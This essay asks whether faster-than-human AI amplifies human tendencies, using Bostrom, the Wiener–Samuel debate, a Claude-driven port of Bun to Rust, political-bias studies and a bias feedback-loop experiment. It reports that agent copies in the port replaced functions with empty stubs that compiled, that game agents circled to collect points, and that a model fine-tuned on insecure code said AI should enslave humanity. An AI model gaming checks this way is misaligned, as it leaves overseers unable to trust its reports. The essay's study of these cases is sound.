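# Would faster-than-human machine intelligence amplify human good and harm, and could its consequences be foreseen?

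## What does the claim say, and what is "faster than human"?

Faster-than-human machine intelligence is a computer system that could do a person's mental work in a small fraction of the time. No existing system can do this for all mental work, though current AI programs are already faster than people at some jobs. The debate about its consequences goes back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that the operators of a fast machine might notice its mistake too late to stop it. One view is that a very fast intelligence would magnify the values and habits of the people who make and use it, for both good and harm, and that its makers might or might not be able to foresee the results.

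The claim has three parts, which need separate tests. The amplification claim is that the machine increases the effects of existing human tendencies. The symmetry claim is that speed adds to good about as much as to harm, so hopeful and fearful forecasters can start from the same premises. The foreseeability claim is usually worded so that it cannot be false, because it holds only that the consequences "may or may not" be foreseeable. The version worth testing is that people could predict the important unintended consequences before they put the machine to use.

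Any one of these can hold while the other two fail. Suppose a bank trains a lending program on the past decisions of loan officers who tended to turn away applicants from one part of town. Amplification holds, because the program handles in a minute what the officers handled in a month and turns away far more people than they could. Symmetry fails if the officers' better habits, such as hearing out an applicant with an odd work history, left no trace in the records for the program to learn from. If the bank learns of the pattern only from a lawsuit, then nobody foresaw the harm.

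For symmetry without amplification, take the orthogonality thesis of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of this debate. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, illustrates it with a mind as able as Einstein's whose final goal is to count the blades of grass in a yard. Such a machine would enlarge nobody's habits. Its goal might be an accident of training, and its speed would serve a lucky accident as well as an unlucky one. (Bostrom himself expects catastrophe unless people take great care, so he would accept the shared premises and reject the even odds.)

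A machine's consequences can also be foreseeable when it doesn't amplify human good and harm. For example, engineers warn that a bug in a trading program will lose money on a certain kind of day, but the managers run it anyway, and it loses the money in seconds. The engineers predicted the result exactly, but the bug did not reflect anyone's values and could never have produced a matching gain.

### Speed, copies and quality

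The plainest case of "faster than human" is what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence, which EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* defines as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. His simplest example is an emulation, a working software copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. The blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces a passage in which an emulation at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. That is roughly right, since eight hours times a million is a little over 900 years. Bostrom also describes the slower of these two minds watching a dropped teacup fall for several hours. That is too long for a one-metre fall, which takes about 0.45 seconds and would seem to last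 an hour and a quarter at that speed, but the outside world would still seem very slow to such a mind.

These multiples are based on hardware speeds. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives his figures, which put computer components at about ten million times the speed of neurons and the signals between them at about two million times. How much of that speed would carry over to thinking depends on how many machine steps it takes to imitate one step of a neuron, and nobody knows that number. The web essay *How smart could a superintelligence get?* acknowledges this and offers a guess that it is not well over a thousand switches in a row. Dividing ten million by a thousand gives 10,000, Bostrom's lower example, which assumes ideal hardware that nobody has built.

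Running many copies of a mind is different from running one mind faster. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* gives Bostrom's term for a large number of smaller minds that together far outperform any existing thinker across many fields. This form suits work that splits into parts. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. Groups also spend time communicating. Their members bring different knowledge, but the guide says this is only a partial advantage because a single fast mind could try varied approaches in turn. A reader in the discussion under the guide was more pessimistic about adding minds, and claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between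 1800 and 2000. Others replied that the early scientists had taken the easy discoveries. The reader had not put the counts online, so the figure is weak evidence, but it is reasonable to doubt how much simply adding minds would help.

A machine could also think better than a human, not only faster. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes a system at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. An ape that thought a thousand times faster would still not do algebra. Whether quality differs from speed is open to argument. The forum thread *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important* raises the challenge that a person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation step by step, so a better mind might be only a much faster one. That is true in principle, but in practice someone who worked through a chess program's calculations by hand would need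 lifetimes to produce one move and would not understand it.

The amplification claim fits some of these three cases better than others. A mind that is only faster has the thoughts a person would have had, but sooner. Copies of one mind repeat the same habits and mistakes in many places, whereas the same number of people would make different mistakes. A mind that thinks better could arrive at aims and methods that no person ever had, and it would then be much less clear which human tendency it was amplifying.

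### Ten to a hundred times

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, assumes lower speeds than Bostrom and defines "powerful AI" by its quality and number of copies as well as its speed. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay, describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work by itself on a task for days or weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the response time of the physical world or of other software may slow it down. Amodei used the same definition in an earlier, more hopeful essay.

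A machine that thinks at 100 times human speed does the equivalent of 800 hours of human thinking in an eight-hour working day, or 20 working weeks at 40 hours a week. At ten times human speed, it does 80 hours, or two weeks. If the faster machine also runs overnight, while its supervisor is away from five in the evening until nine the next morning, it does another 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks.

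The limit that Amodei mentions sharply reduces these figures. A chemist might spend 36 hours of a 40-hour job thinking and writing, and four waiting for a reaction to finish. At 100 times human speed, the thinking and writing take 22 minutes, but the reaction still takes four hours, so the whole job finishes about nine times sooner. Amodei's own numbers also vary. Later in the essay he says AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans", but in the same sentence he says his imagined country of AI geniuses can take ten cognitive actions for every one that everyone else takes. His definition is therefore not much more precise than an order of magnitude.

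### Where speed stood in 2026

Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Sumner, wanted to move it from Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, to Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory mistakes. In his July post *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes doing this between 3 and 14 May with a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is writing about his employer's product.

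The old code was 535,496 lines long. One engineer, Sumner, supervised about 64 copies of Claude for 11 days. He first spent three hours with the model writing a guide to translating one language into the other, and tested the guide on three of the 1,448 files. The copies then worked in loops in which one wrote code, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. At the peak they produced about 1,300 lines a minute, none of which worked at first. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that the compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the copies fixed between midnight and late morning while the team slept. Getting the tests to pass took most of the remaining week.

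Two minutes into the full run, the copies began to undo each other's work. Later, when instructed to get everything to compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins that compiled. Sumner changed the instructions, and they stopped doing this within hours.

Sumner guesses that three engineers would have needed about a year. The port took 11 days, which is about 33 times faster in elapsed time. But three engineers would work roughly 6,000 hours in a year, while 64 copies running around the clock for 11 days work almost 17,000, so each hour of a copy's time replaced about twenty minutes of an engineer's. Both totals are rough, since the human one rests on Sumner's guess and a slow disk sometimes froze the machine for minutes. Still, they suggest that the time saved came from running many copies without breaks, which makes the port better evidence about the effect of adding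 copies than about the speed of each one.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in the released version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a sign that the new Bun was running on users' machines. On whether the result could be repeated, Gergely lists what it took: a motivated engineer who knew the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how it would turn out. The work cost around $165,000 at list prices.

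Newer cases point the same way, at varying speeds. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one Microsoft engineer, supported by a team, led most of the work of moving GitHub's Copilot software to Rust. The move came to over 800,000 lines and took about three and a half months, three to seven times faster than the one or two years he estimated for a whole team. The team moved one component at a time and shipped 135 releases during the work, so the pace depended largely on human caution. Anthropic describes a much quicker job, in which hundreds of agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) turned a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. All of these were translations, where the old program defines what the new one should do. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports that a team at OpenAI built a new product, for advertising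 in ChatGPT, in six weeks with no human-written code. The speaker who described the project named sloppy code and unsafe actions by agents among the failures.

Results outside translation are more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, estimates that the company's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks the figure is 35 percent. Agents succeed at 79 percent of assignments to monitor a training run and at 25 percent of those to write code for serving a model to users. Even if an agent writes code quickly, it is slow overall when it fails three times in four, because checking and repeating its work takes time.

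OpenAI also warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). The same article reports that each researcher now runs the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. This figure measures activity, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* had already objected to a smaller figure of this kind because OpenAI had not shown a matching rise in scientific output.

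### Unintended and unforeseen

An unintended consequence is one that nobody aimed at, while an unforeseen consequence is one that nobody predicted. People often use the two words interchangeably, which confuses the claim about foreseeability, because a result can be unintended but entirely foreseen. For example, a doctor may prescribe a drug knowing that it will make some patients drowsy, without wanting it to.

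The Bun port introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and now failed. Nobody wanted them, but Sumner thought a change of that size was impossible without some. He foresaw the kind of fault but not the particular instances. One came from replacing a Zig command with a Rust command that looks almost the same. Zig's "assert" check always runs the code inside it, but the Rust command is removed from the finished program, along with its contents. One such check also did necessary work, which silently stopped for users while the developers' test version ran perfectly.

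Another regression cut the number of file names that Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit that limit. A comment in the new code had marked the number behind the limit as a temporary stand-in, but nobody acted on it before the limit caused problems.

Much larger predictions can also be clear about the general kind of event but not the particular one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear to Anthropic that AI might one day help to produce biological weapons or misbehave on its own, but less clear what exact form the danger would take or how to test for it. He is describing his own company's foresight in hindsight, which is a reason to trust the account somewhat less. Still, such foresight is enough to justify worry, though it gives a legislator very little to write into law. At the time, Anthropic asked only that developers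 disclose their safety procedures and tests.

The remedy for an unintended harm also depends on whether anyone foresaw it. If the makers foresee a harm and go ahead anyway, better prediction won't help. They have to decide differently, or someone else needs the power to stop them. If nobody foresees it, more testing may help, as may a slow release that lets the fault appear while it is small. Sumner's team could tolerate 19 faults it had not predicted individually because a patch could undo each one.

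## Does a machine carry its designers' values?

A machine can magnify its designers' values only if it carries them. In 1960 two men who knew the computers of their day disagreed in the journal *Science* about whether a machine's output could reflect anything other than its designers' values. Computers were spreading fast. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) reports that American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later.

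### The checkers program

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued against the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody put it in. People who held this belief tended to assume that a man-made machine must always stay under human control. His main counterexample was an IBM checkers program. The simplest program of this kind gives a fixed weight to each of several factors, such as pieces won or lost and freedom of movement, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also periodically reviews its past games and looks for the weights that best fit the games it won. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could beat the person who wrote it. Wiener concluded that its maker no longer fully controlled it, and that it showed originality even in the weights behind its strategy.

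Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his answer. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and puts out only what has been put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by the programmer's rules, and that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion.

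The two men largely agreed on how the program worked. Samuel chose its aim, the factors it considered, and the rule for adjusting the weights. He did not choose the final weights, and he could hardly have done so, since the program played better with them than he did. He "put them in" only if a person puts in everything that follows from his instructions. In that sense, Samuel was right about checkers and about every program since, but a person can still be appalled by what follows from his own instructions.

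Wiener's own examples are of this kind. A learning machine for nuclear war would have to train on war games, because nobody could survive enough real wars to teach it. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices the nation. Every step of that policy would be a "subsidiary intention" in Samuel's sense. Wiener also retells "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory, which he would never have wished for. So Wiener advised people to be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is "the purpose which we really desire". Like Samuel, he assumed that people put purposes into machines.

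Another of Wiener's arguments does suppose that a machine could have purposes of its own. He wrote that slave owners wanted slaves who were both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible, and that a clever Greek slave must often have ruled his Roman master. The checkers program doesn't support this argument, because its only goal was to win at checkers. Samuel was not persuaded, and the abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

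Wiener had once been much closer to Samuel's position. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) comments on a paper from about 1952 in which Wiener argued that machines endanger people only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Wiener also argued that the age of the machine could be one of the greatest periods of human prosperity and culture if people kept control of their means of production. Together, these views are an early version of the amplification claim, in which machines add to human failings and prosperity but bring no purposes of their own. Samuel thought Wiener believed this because he expected computers to remain far simpler than brains.

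As computers improved, Wiener became much more worried. In revised drafts, Samuel (1981) acknowledged that the gap in complexity had narrowed but added that Wiener's earlier conclusion "is still valid". Samuel also objected to people blaming the computer "for man's failings". Yet Wiener never stopped holding people responsible. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness", because people were so dazzled by the word "machine" that they did not work out what machines could and could not do. On that view, even a machine that does something nobody wanted can amplify a human fault, carelessness about what to ask for.

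### Would a more intelligent machine choose better goals?

The orthogonality thesis holds that even a highly intelligent mind could have almost any goal, such as counting blades of grass. The thesis depends on a narrow sense of "intelligence", which Bostrom (2012) defines in *The Superintelligent Will* as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows a few exceptions, such as a very simple system that might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, or a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a goal that respects people might still be hard in practice.

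If the thesis is right, designers cannot rely on a machine's intelligence to remove their bad values or supply good ones they left out. Bostrom describes two cases in which people could predict a machine's goals from the humans behind it. In the first, the designers can give it a stable goal of their choosing, and a more intelligent machine pursues that goal more resourcefully, which directly amplifies the designers' values. In the second, engineers copy a human brain into software and the copy inherits that person's motives, although copying or later improvement could corrupt them.

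Today's language models, the programs behind chatbots, fit neither case well. Their makers do not write a goal directly into them, and the models learn from the writing of millions of people, not from one person's brain. Bostrom also expected a machine with a simple goal to be easier to build than one with human-like values. That now looks less certain than it did in 2012, because language models pick up a good deal of human opinion before anyone tries to give them a goal.

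Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* sets out some philosophers' arguments that a superintelligence would reason its way to good goals. Müller and Cannon argue that because humans can ask whether their goals are sensible, a mind that reasons better than humans should be able to do so too, and should see that making endless paperclips is not worthwhile. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence that learning about the world and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other. If they do, a system that becomes highly intelligent would probably become moral too.

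Häggström's argument is more abstract. Suppose that objective moral truths exist, that a superintelligence could know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is motivated to do it. It seems to follow that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths. Only 41 percent accepted or leaned towards the link between judgement and motivation, and 45 percent leaned the other way.

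If any of these arguments worked, the amplification claim would fail, but in a way that most people would welcome. A superintelligence built by a cruel government would not be cruel. Nor would a superintelligence inherit the moral mistakes of well-meaning designers, though they might object to being corrected.

Dung replies that a machine could understand morality without caring about it. It could write excellent papers on ethics while its only goal was to make paperclips, and it would have no reason to change that goal, because the change would leave it with fewer paperclips. Dung answers Häggström's argument by saying that philosophers who link judgement to motivation are describing what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, they can deny that its moral judgement was sincere, but this does not prevent the killing.

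One objection is that people do change their final goals. Dung answers that they do not change their most basic drives, such as the need for air, and that an AI system's goals may come from a process separate from its reasoning. In reinforcement learning, engineers define a reward, which is a score that training pushes the system to increase. They can train a system to be very good at increasing almost any such score. Some game-playing systems learned to collect points indefinitely by moving in circles instead of playing the game as its designers intended.

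This shows that a system can combine great skill with a pointless goal, which is enough to defend the orthogonality thesis. But it does little to answer Railton's argument, because he only needs to show that an intelligent and immoral machine is unlikely. A system can master a video game without learning much about people. Dung leaves open whether almost any reward could also produce the ability to solve a wide range of real-world problems. Until someone answers that question, it would be unwise to count on intelligence to remove the designers' faults.

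### How values get into a language model

A company first trains a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. A second stage, called post-training, turns the model into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some requests. Values can enter at either stage, and do so in at least four ways.

Designers' values can enter a model through its training data. The company decides which texts to include, and opinions that are common in them become more likely in the model's answers. People also compare pairs of answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more common. The model is therefore influenced by the raters' tastes, and by users' tastes when a company trains on their approval, as OpenAI did for the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. Companies also write specifications of how a model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution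 and OpenAI's Model Spec, and use them in training. They often place shorter instructions ahead of each conversation.

The fourth route, company incentives, works through the other three. A company chooses its data, raters and rules to attract customers and get permission to operate. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, require services offered to the public to uphold core socialist values. A model that complies may reflect the law more than its engineers' values. The written specification is the only one of the four routes in which designers directly state what they want.

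Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tried to find out which stage of training introduces one kind of bias. They compared seven pairs of small models, each pair from a different company. One model in each pair had gone through only the first stage of training, and the other through both. The researchers gave the models 79 scenarios about conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably and which less. They swapped the countries' names and roles, and kept the 31 scenarios in which the answer usually changed to the other country when the opposite question was asked, as it would if it reflected a real preference.

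Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most. Before post-training it was close to neutral about China, even though it had learned mainly from Chinese text. Afterwards, the odds were about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Post-training moved six of the seven families towards their company's home region. All three Western models moved away from China, and three of the four Chinese ones moved towards it. However, with only seven families, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance one time in eight. Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly favouring China. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the models may have had leanings before post-training that multiple-choice questions did not reveal.

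The Qwen result is strong evidence that post-training can introduce a national bias that was not visible before. It does not show who wanted the bias or which part of post-training produced it.

### Nineteen models and 3,991 political figures

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, looked for political differences between finished models. The study, published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026, covers 19 models from companies and organisations in eight countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France. The researchers asked each model about 3,991 politically relevant people from recent history, mostly politicians but also activists, judges and writers. They asked in the six official languages of the United Nations, or as many of them as the model supported.

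Models often give inconsistent answers when researchers ask directly for their political opinions, so Buyl and colleagues used two stages. They first asked a model to describe a person, for example with "Tell me about Edward Snowden", without hinting that they were interested in its attitude. They then started a new conversation, showed the same model its description, and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The first stage resembles ordinary chatbot use. A weakness of the second is that each model grades its own writing, so its leanings could affect the grade as well as the description.

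To compare the models, the researchers tagged the political figures by ideology, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and averaged the scores for each of the 61 tags. Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Models from Arab countries were less favourable to them and differed most from the rest. The contrast was especially clear between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models gave higher scores to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and lower scores to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

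The same models also answered differently depending on the language of the question. They were more critical of the West in Russian and more favourable to pro-China figures in Chinese. Bladon and Bent found a similar effect in a model from the French company Mistral, whose odds were about four to one against France in English and about three to two in its favour in French. The English odds are unreliable, because the model assigned the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 9 percent. Still, the same company made the model whatever the language, so its designers' values are a poor explanation for a change that comes from translating the question.

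Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to people with progressive views, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty and central authority. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI were closer to Grok than to Gemini, contrary to what the companies' reputations would suggest. In China, Baidu's model was relatively supportive of Chinese policies, and Alibaba's was more international in outlook. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu was building for customers at home, while Alibaba wanted to do well in international rankings. If so, the difference reflects the companies' markets and not necessarily anyone's beliefs.

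The study's title attributes the differences to the ideology of the models' creators, but the researchers did not measure what the creators believed. They compared models by company and region, and say they did not try to identify the causes because most companies had disclosed too little about how they built their models. The same pattern could arise if engineers wanted to promote an ideology, obeyed a national law, hired local raters, or used whatever texts were easiest to get. Also, not every model supports all six languages, so the differences between regional averages may partly reflect differences between languages.

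The stated aim of Teuken's makers, in Germany, was to reflect European values better than models centred on English do. Its answers in French and Spanish were clear outliers towards the progressive and pluralist end of the study's main scale. This fits the makers' aim, but we can't tell from one model how often such aims succeed.

A model's values can also differ from those common in its makers' country. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, found that ChatGPT's values differed from the average American's. This does not show that ChatGPT's values differ from its developers', because the staff of an AI company in San Francisco are not representative of Americans.

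De Bie, one of the researchers on the 19-model study, thinks the effects may be small in any one answer but substantial across the huge number of people who use these systems (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*). Scale would then amplify bias even if no model were more biased than the people it learned from. Finding out whether models also exaggerate the biases they learn requires experiments that compare a model's bias with that of its data. The 19 models date from 2024, and most of the companies have since released newer ones, so the ranking of particular companies may have changed, though the general finding may well hold.

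### Bad behaviour that nobody trained

The studies of political bias are compatible with Samuel's view, because a pro-China answer might come from a rule or a rating that some person supplied. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a result that is harder to trace to anyone's instructions, and they published it in *Nature* in January 2026. They took GPT-4o, which already behaved acceptably, and trained it further on the narrow task of writing code with security flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to code.

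Nature Asia's Japanese summary, *整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, reports that the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, while the original rarely did. The retrained model also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0 percent for the original. When the researchers asked for philosophical reflections, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humanity. In other cases it gave violent advice. The researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what people want from the system.

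The researchers also found the effect in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It is still unclear how the behaviour spreads from one task to another, according to Nature Asia. The 20 percent figure applies to questions the researchers selected, so it does not mean that one in five ordinary conversations would go wrong. Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist in Madrid who was not involved in the study, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* that the results were surprisingly broad "in some cases".

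*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up paper, notes that Betley and colleagues did not see the effect when they trained on secure code, so further training alone does not produce it. They also did not see it when they trained on insecure code presented as educational, so the flaws themselves cannot explain the result. A student who asks for an example of a security flaw gets what he asked for, whereas someone who asks for working code and receives a hidden flaw is harmed. A plausible interpretation is that the model learned something about the kind of assistant that would slip flaws into a person's code, and that this affected its other answers.

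Nobody trained the model to say that AI should enslave people, and none of its designers wanted it to. If this was amplification, it did not amplify the designers' values. Samuel could still say that everything came from people, because Betley and colleagues chose the code and the model had already learned from human writing, which contains plenty of cruel advice and many stories about machines that enslave humanity. In that sense, the training may have drawn out a human tendency already in the data.

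The experiment also bears on Railton's argument that moral learning and other learning depend on each other. One kind of bad behaviour led to others, which suggests that a model's values are connected. A designer might hope that good behaviour spreads in the same way, though the experiment did not test that. The retrained model could still answer questions and write code while giving hostile advice, so the experiment gives less reason to hope that intelligence depends on good values.

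### Intended, rewarded and learned values

The phrase "designers' values" conflates three things that can differ. A system's intended values are what its makers want it to pursue. Its rewarded values are what its training favours, through a score, human ratings or examples to imitate. Its learned values are what it pursues in new situations, which people can only infer from its behaviour or by studying its inner workings.

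In checkers the three are almost the same. Samuel wanted the program to win, winning is easy to define, and the program could do nothing except play. This may be why he found it natural to say that the machine's intentions were his own. In the video game, the designers wanted the system to play properly but rewarded it for points, so it moved in circles to collect them. Wiener's war machine would fail in the same way, with much worse results.

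In the experiment on insecure code, the model learned to write the flawed code that its training examples favoured, but it also learned to behave badly in conversations that the examples never covered. Better instructions would not necessarily prevent this. The same examples can be consistent with several different lessons, and a test that resembles the training may not reveal which one the model has learned. If raters give high marks to an assistant's honest answers, for example, it might learn to be honest or to say whatever raters believe is true. Nobody can tell which it has learned until it is asked a question that the raters would get wrong.

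What a fast machine would amplify depends on what it learned. If it learned what its designers intended, it would amplify their values, including any bad ones. If it learned what the raters rewarded, it might amplify their liking for confident or flattering answers, which is a human tendency but not one the designers meant to promote. If it learned to go round in circles for points, it would amplify no human value. The amplification claim is therefore more plausible about human tendencies in general than about designers' values, because a tendency can enter through the data or the ratings without anyone choosing it.

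The answer also depends on who counts as a designer. The executives who set a company's aims, the engineers who choose the data and the contractors who rate the answers may want different things, and a government may overrule all of them. Buyl and colleagues recommend that regulators require openness about design choices instead of trying to enforce neutrality, which they think nobody can define. If a company published a specification for its model, outsiders could compare the company's stated intentions with the model's behavior. They would also need details of the data and ratings to work out whether a mismatch came from what the company rewarded or from what the model learned.

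## Does AI enlarge the human tendencies it learns?

### The law of amplification

The computer scientist Kentaro Toyama came to a version of the amplification claim after seeing computers fail to reduce poverty. He helped found Microsoft's research laboratory in India and, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, worked on more than 50 projects in his five years there. He wrote in Communications of the ACM that most of them ended as pilots with little lasting effect. He found that the few successes depended on competent and committed organisations running the projects, and that dysfunctional ones failed however good the technology was.

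Toyama calls this the law of amplification. He describes technology as "only a magnifier of human intent and capacity" and adds that it is not a substitute, in a passage reproduced in LIRNEasia's *Can telecenters and OLPC end poverty?* (2010).

The law is easiest to understand as multiplication. Suppose pupils gain ten points a year on a test at a good school and two at a weak one. If computers added three points everywhere, the gains would be thirteen and five, and the gap would stay at eight points. If computers instead multiplied each school's gain by one and a half, the gains would be fifteen and three, and the gap would grow to twelve. Toyama reports a pattern more like the second in *How the human condition limits the power of technology*, where he writes that good schools use technology to improve learning, while the distraction makes underperforming schools worse.

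Toyama's evidence consists mostly of cases. The summary of his talk *Geek Heresy* describes teachers in Bangalore who leave computers locked in dusty cabinets because they don't know what to do with them. The main users of shared village computers were young men who played games and watched films or pornography. Digital Green, a project that shows farming videos to villagers, could buy all the camcorders it wanted. According to a passage quoted in the World Bank's *Technophiles, beware*, the project was limited by the number of groups already doing good work with farmers.

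The best evidence for the law is that gadgets which worked well in pilots, with dedicated researchers and capable partners, did nothing or did harm once indifferent administrators took them over. This is close to a test of the law, because the people changed while the technology stayed the same. But the projects also grew, and Toyama himself judged both the organisations and the outcomes. He may have been more willing to call a group capable if its project had worked.

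Boston Review's *Affirmative Action Engineering*, a reply to Toyama, points out that most projects fail even in Silicon Valley, where people have plenty of skill and motivation. A high failure rate in India is therefore weak evidence for his law, and the reply argues that the successes matter more.

Other critics deny that tools are neutral. Toyama compares technology to a lever, in a passage Newport quotes in *Technology Alone Won't Make You Better at What You Do*. A lever works equally well in whichever direction a person pushes it, but many tools work better in one direction than another. If a messaging app puts a "forward to everyone" button beside each rumour and offers no easy way to check it, the app enlarges its users' love of gossip more than their caution. Even interviews that broadly support Toyama contain an example. In *Amplification (Bridge)*, a development worker recalls that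 only one or two farmers took up composting after a slide show, but many did after seeing a video.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) apply the objection to language models in *The social consequences of AI delegation*. They say these models "are not passive tools", since users did not choose the values behind a model's advice. They also note that AI can give people expertise they could not otherwise get or afford. This is a problem for one part of Toyama's law, that technology cannot replace what is missing. A machine that can do much of a teacher's mental work might partly replace a teacher, which a computer in a cabinet cannot do, but it still might not make anyone want to learn.

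### From 53 percent to 65

Cases like Toyama's cannot measure amplification. Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured it in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* by choosing a tendency simple enough to track at every step. Their experiments had 1,401 participants in total.

In the first experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. This bias was strongest at the start, when they gave that answer 57 percent of the time, and they had largely corrected it by the later rounds.

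Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on the 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets. It classified 65 percent of them as more sad, so a bias of 3 percentage points in the data had grown to 15.

Next, 50 new people worked with the network. On each of 300 trials they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. Before working with the network, they had answered "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. This rose to 50.7 percent in their first round with it and 61.4 percent in their last. These percentages count only their first answers, given before they saw the network's answer for that set, so they had learned the network's bias and were not simply copying its answers.

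The same procedure without a machine had no such effect. A separate group of people studied the first group's answers and then judged new sets. They answered "more sad" 55 percent of the time, not significantly more often than the first group. People who then worked with this second group's answers averaged 51.5 percent, compared with 50.6 percent beforehand, a difference that could easily be chance.

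The contrast arose partly because the network's answers were more lopsided than any group's, and partly because people deferred to it. Participants changed their answer 33 percent of the time when the network disagreed with them, but only 11 percent of the time when another person did. To separate the two causes, the researchers misled some participants about whose answers they were seeing. People who saw human answers labelled as AI changed their own answer 32 percent of the time, while those who saw the network's answers labelled as human did so 17 percent of the time. The label therefore had more effect than the content on how often people changed their answers. Both groups still drifted to about 55 percent "more sad", which suggests that the network's lopsided answers and its reputation each contributed to the larger drift.

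Glickman and Sharot describe the result as a feedback loop in which small errors can snowball. But they ran the loop only once, without training a second network on the answers of the people who had worked with the first, so it is unknown whether the bias would keep growing or level off. The first group tended to correct itself with practice, which is some reason to expect that the bias might level off.

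### Why a small lean becomes a large one

The researchers suspected that the network had used the lean toward "more sad" to make its predictions more accurate. In the simplest case, the faces give no clue to the labels, which are random except that 53 percent are "more sad". A program that answers "more sad" for a share *q* of the sets will then match a share 0.53*q* + 0.47(1 − *q*) of the labels, or 0.47 + 0.06*q*, which is highest when *q* is 1. A program that copies the human proportions and answers "more sad" 53 percent of the time gets 50.2 percent of the labels right, while one that always answers "more sad" gets 53 percent.

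Training rewards accuracy, so it favours the program that always gives the majority answer. When 53% of the labels are "sad", that program labels every face sad. A lean of 3 points from an even split becomes a lean of 50 points, the largest possible, though nobody intended this and the program has no preference for sad faces.

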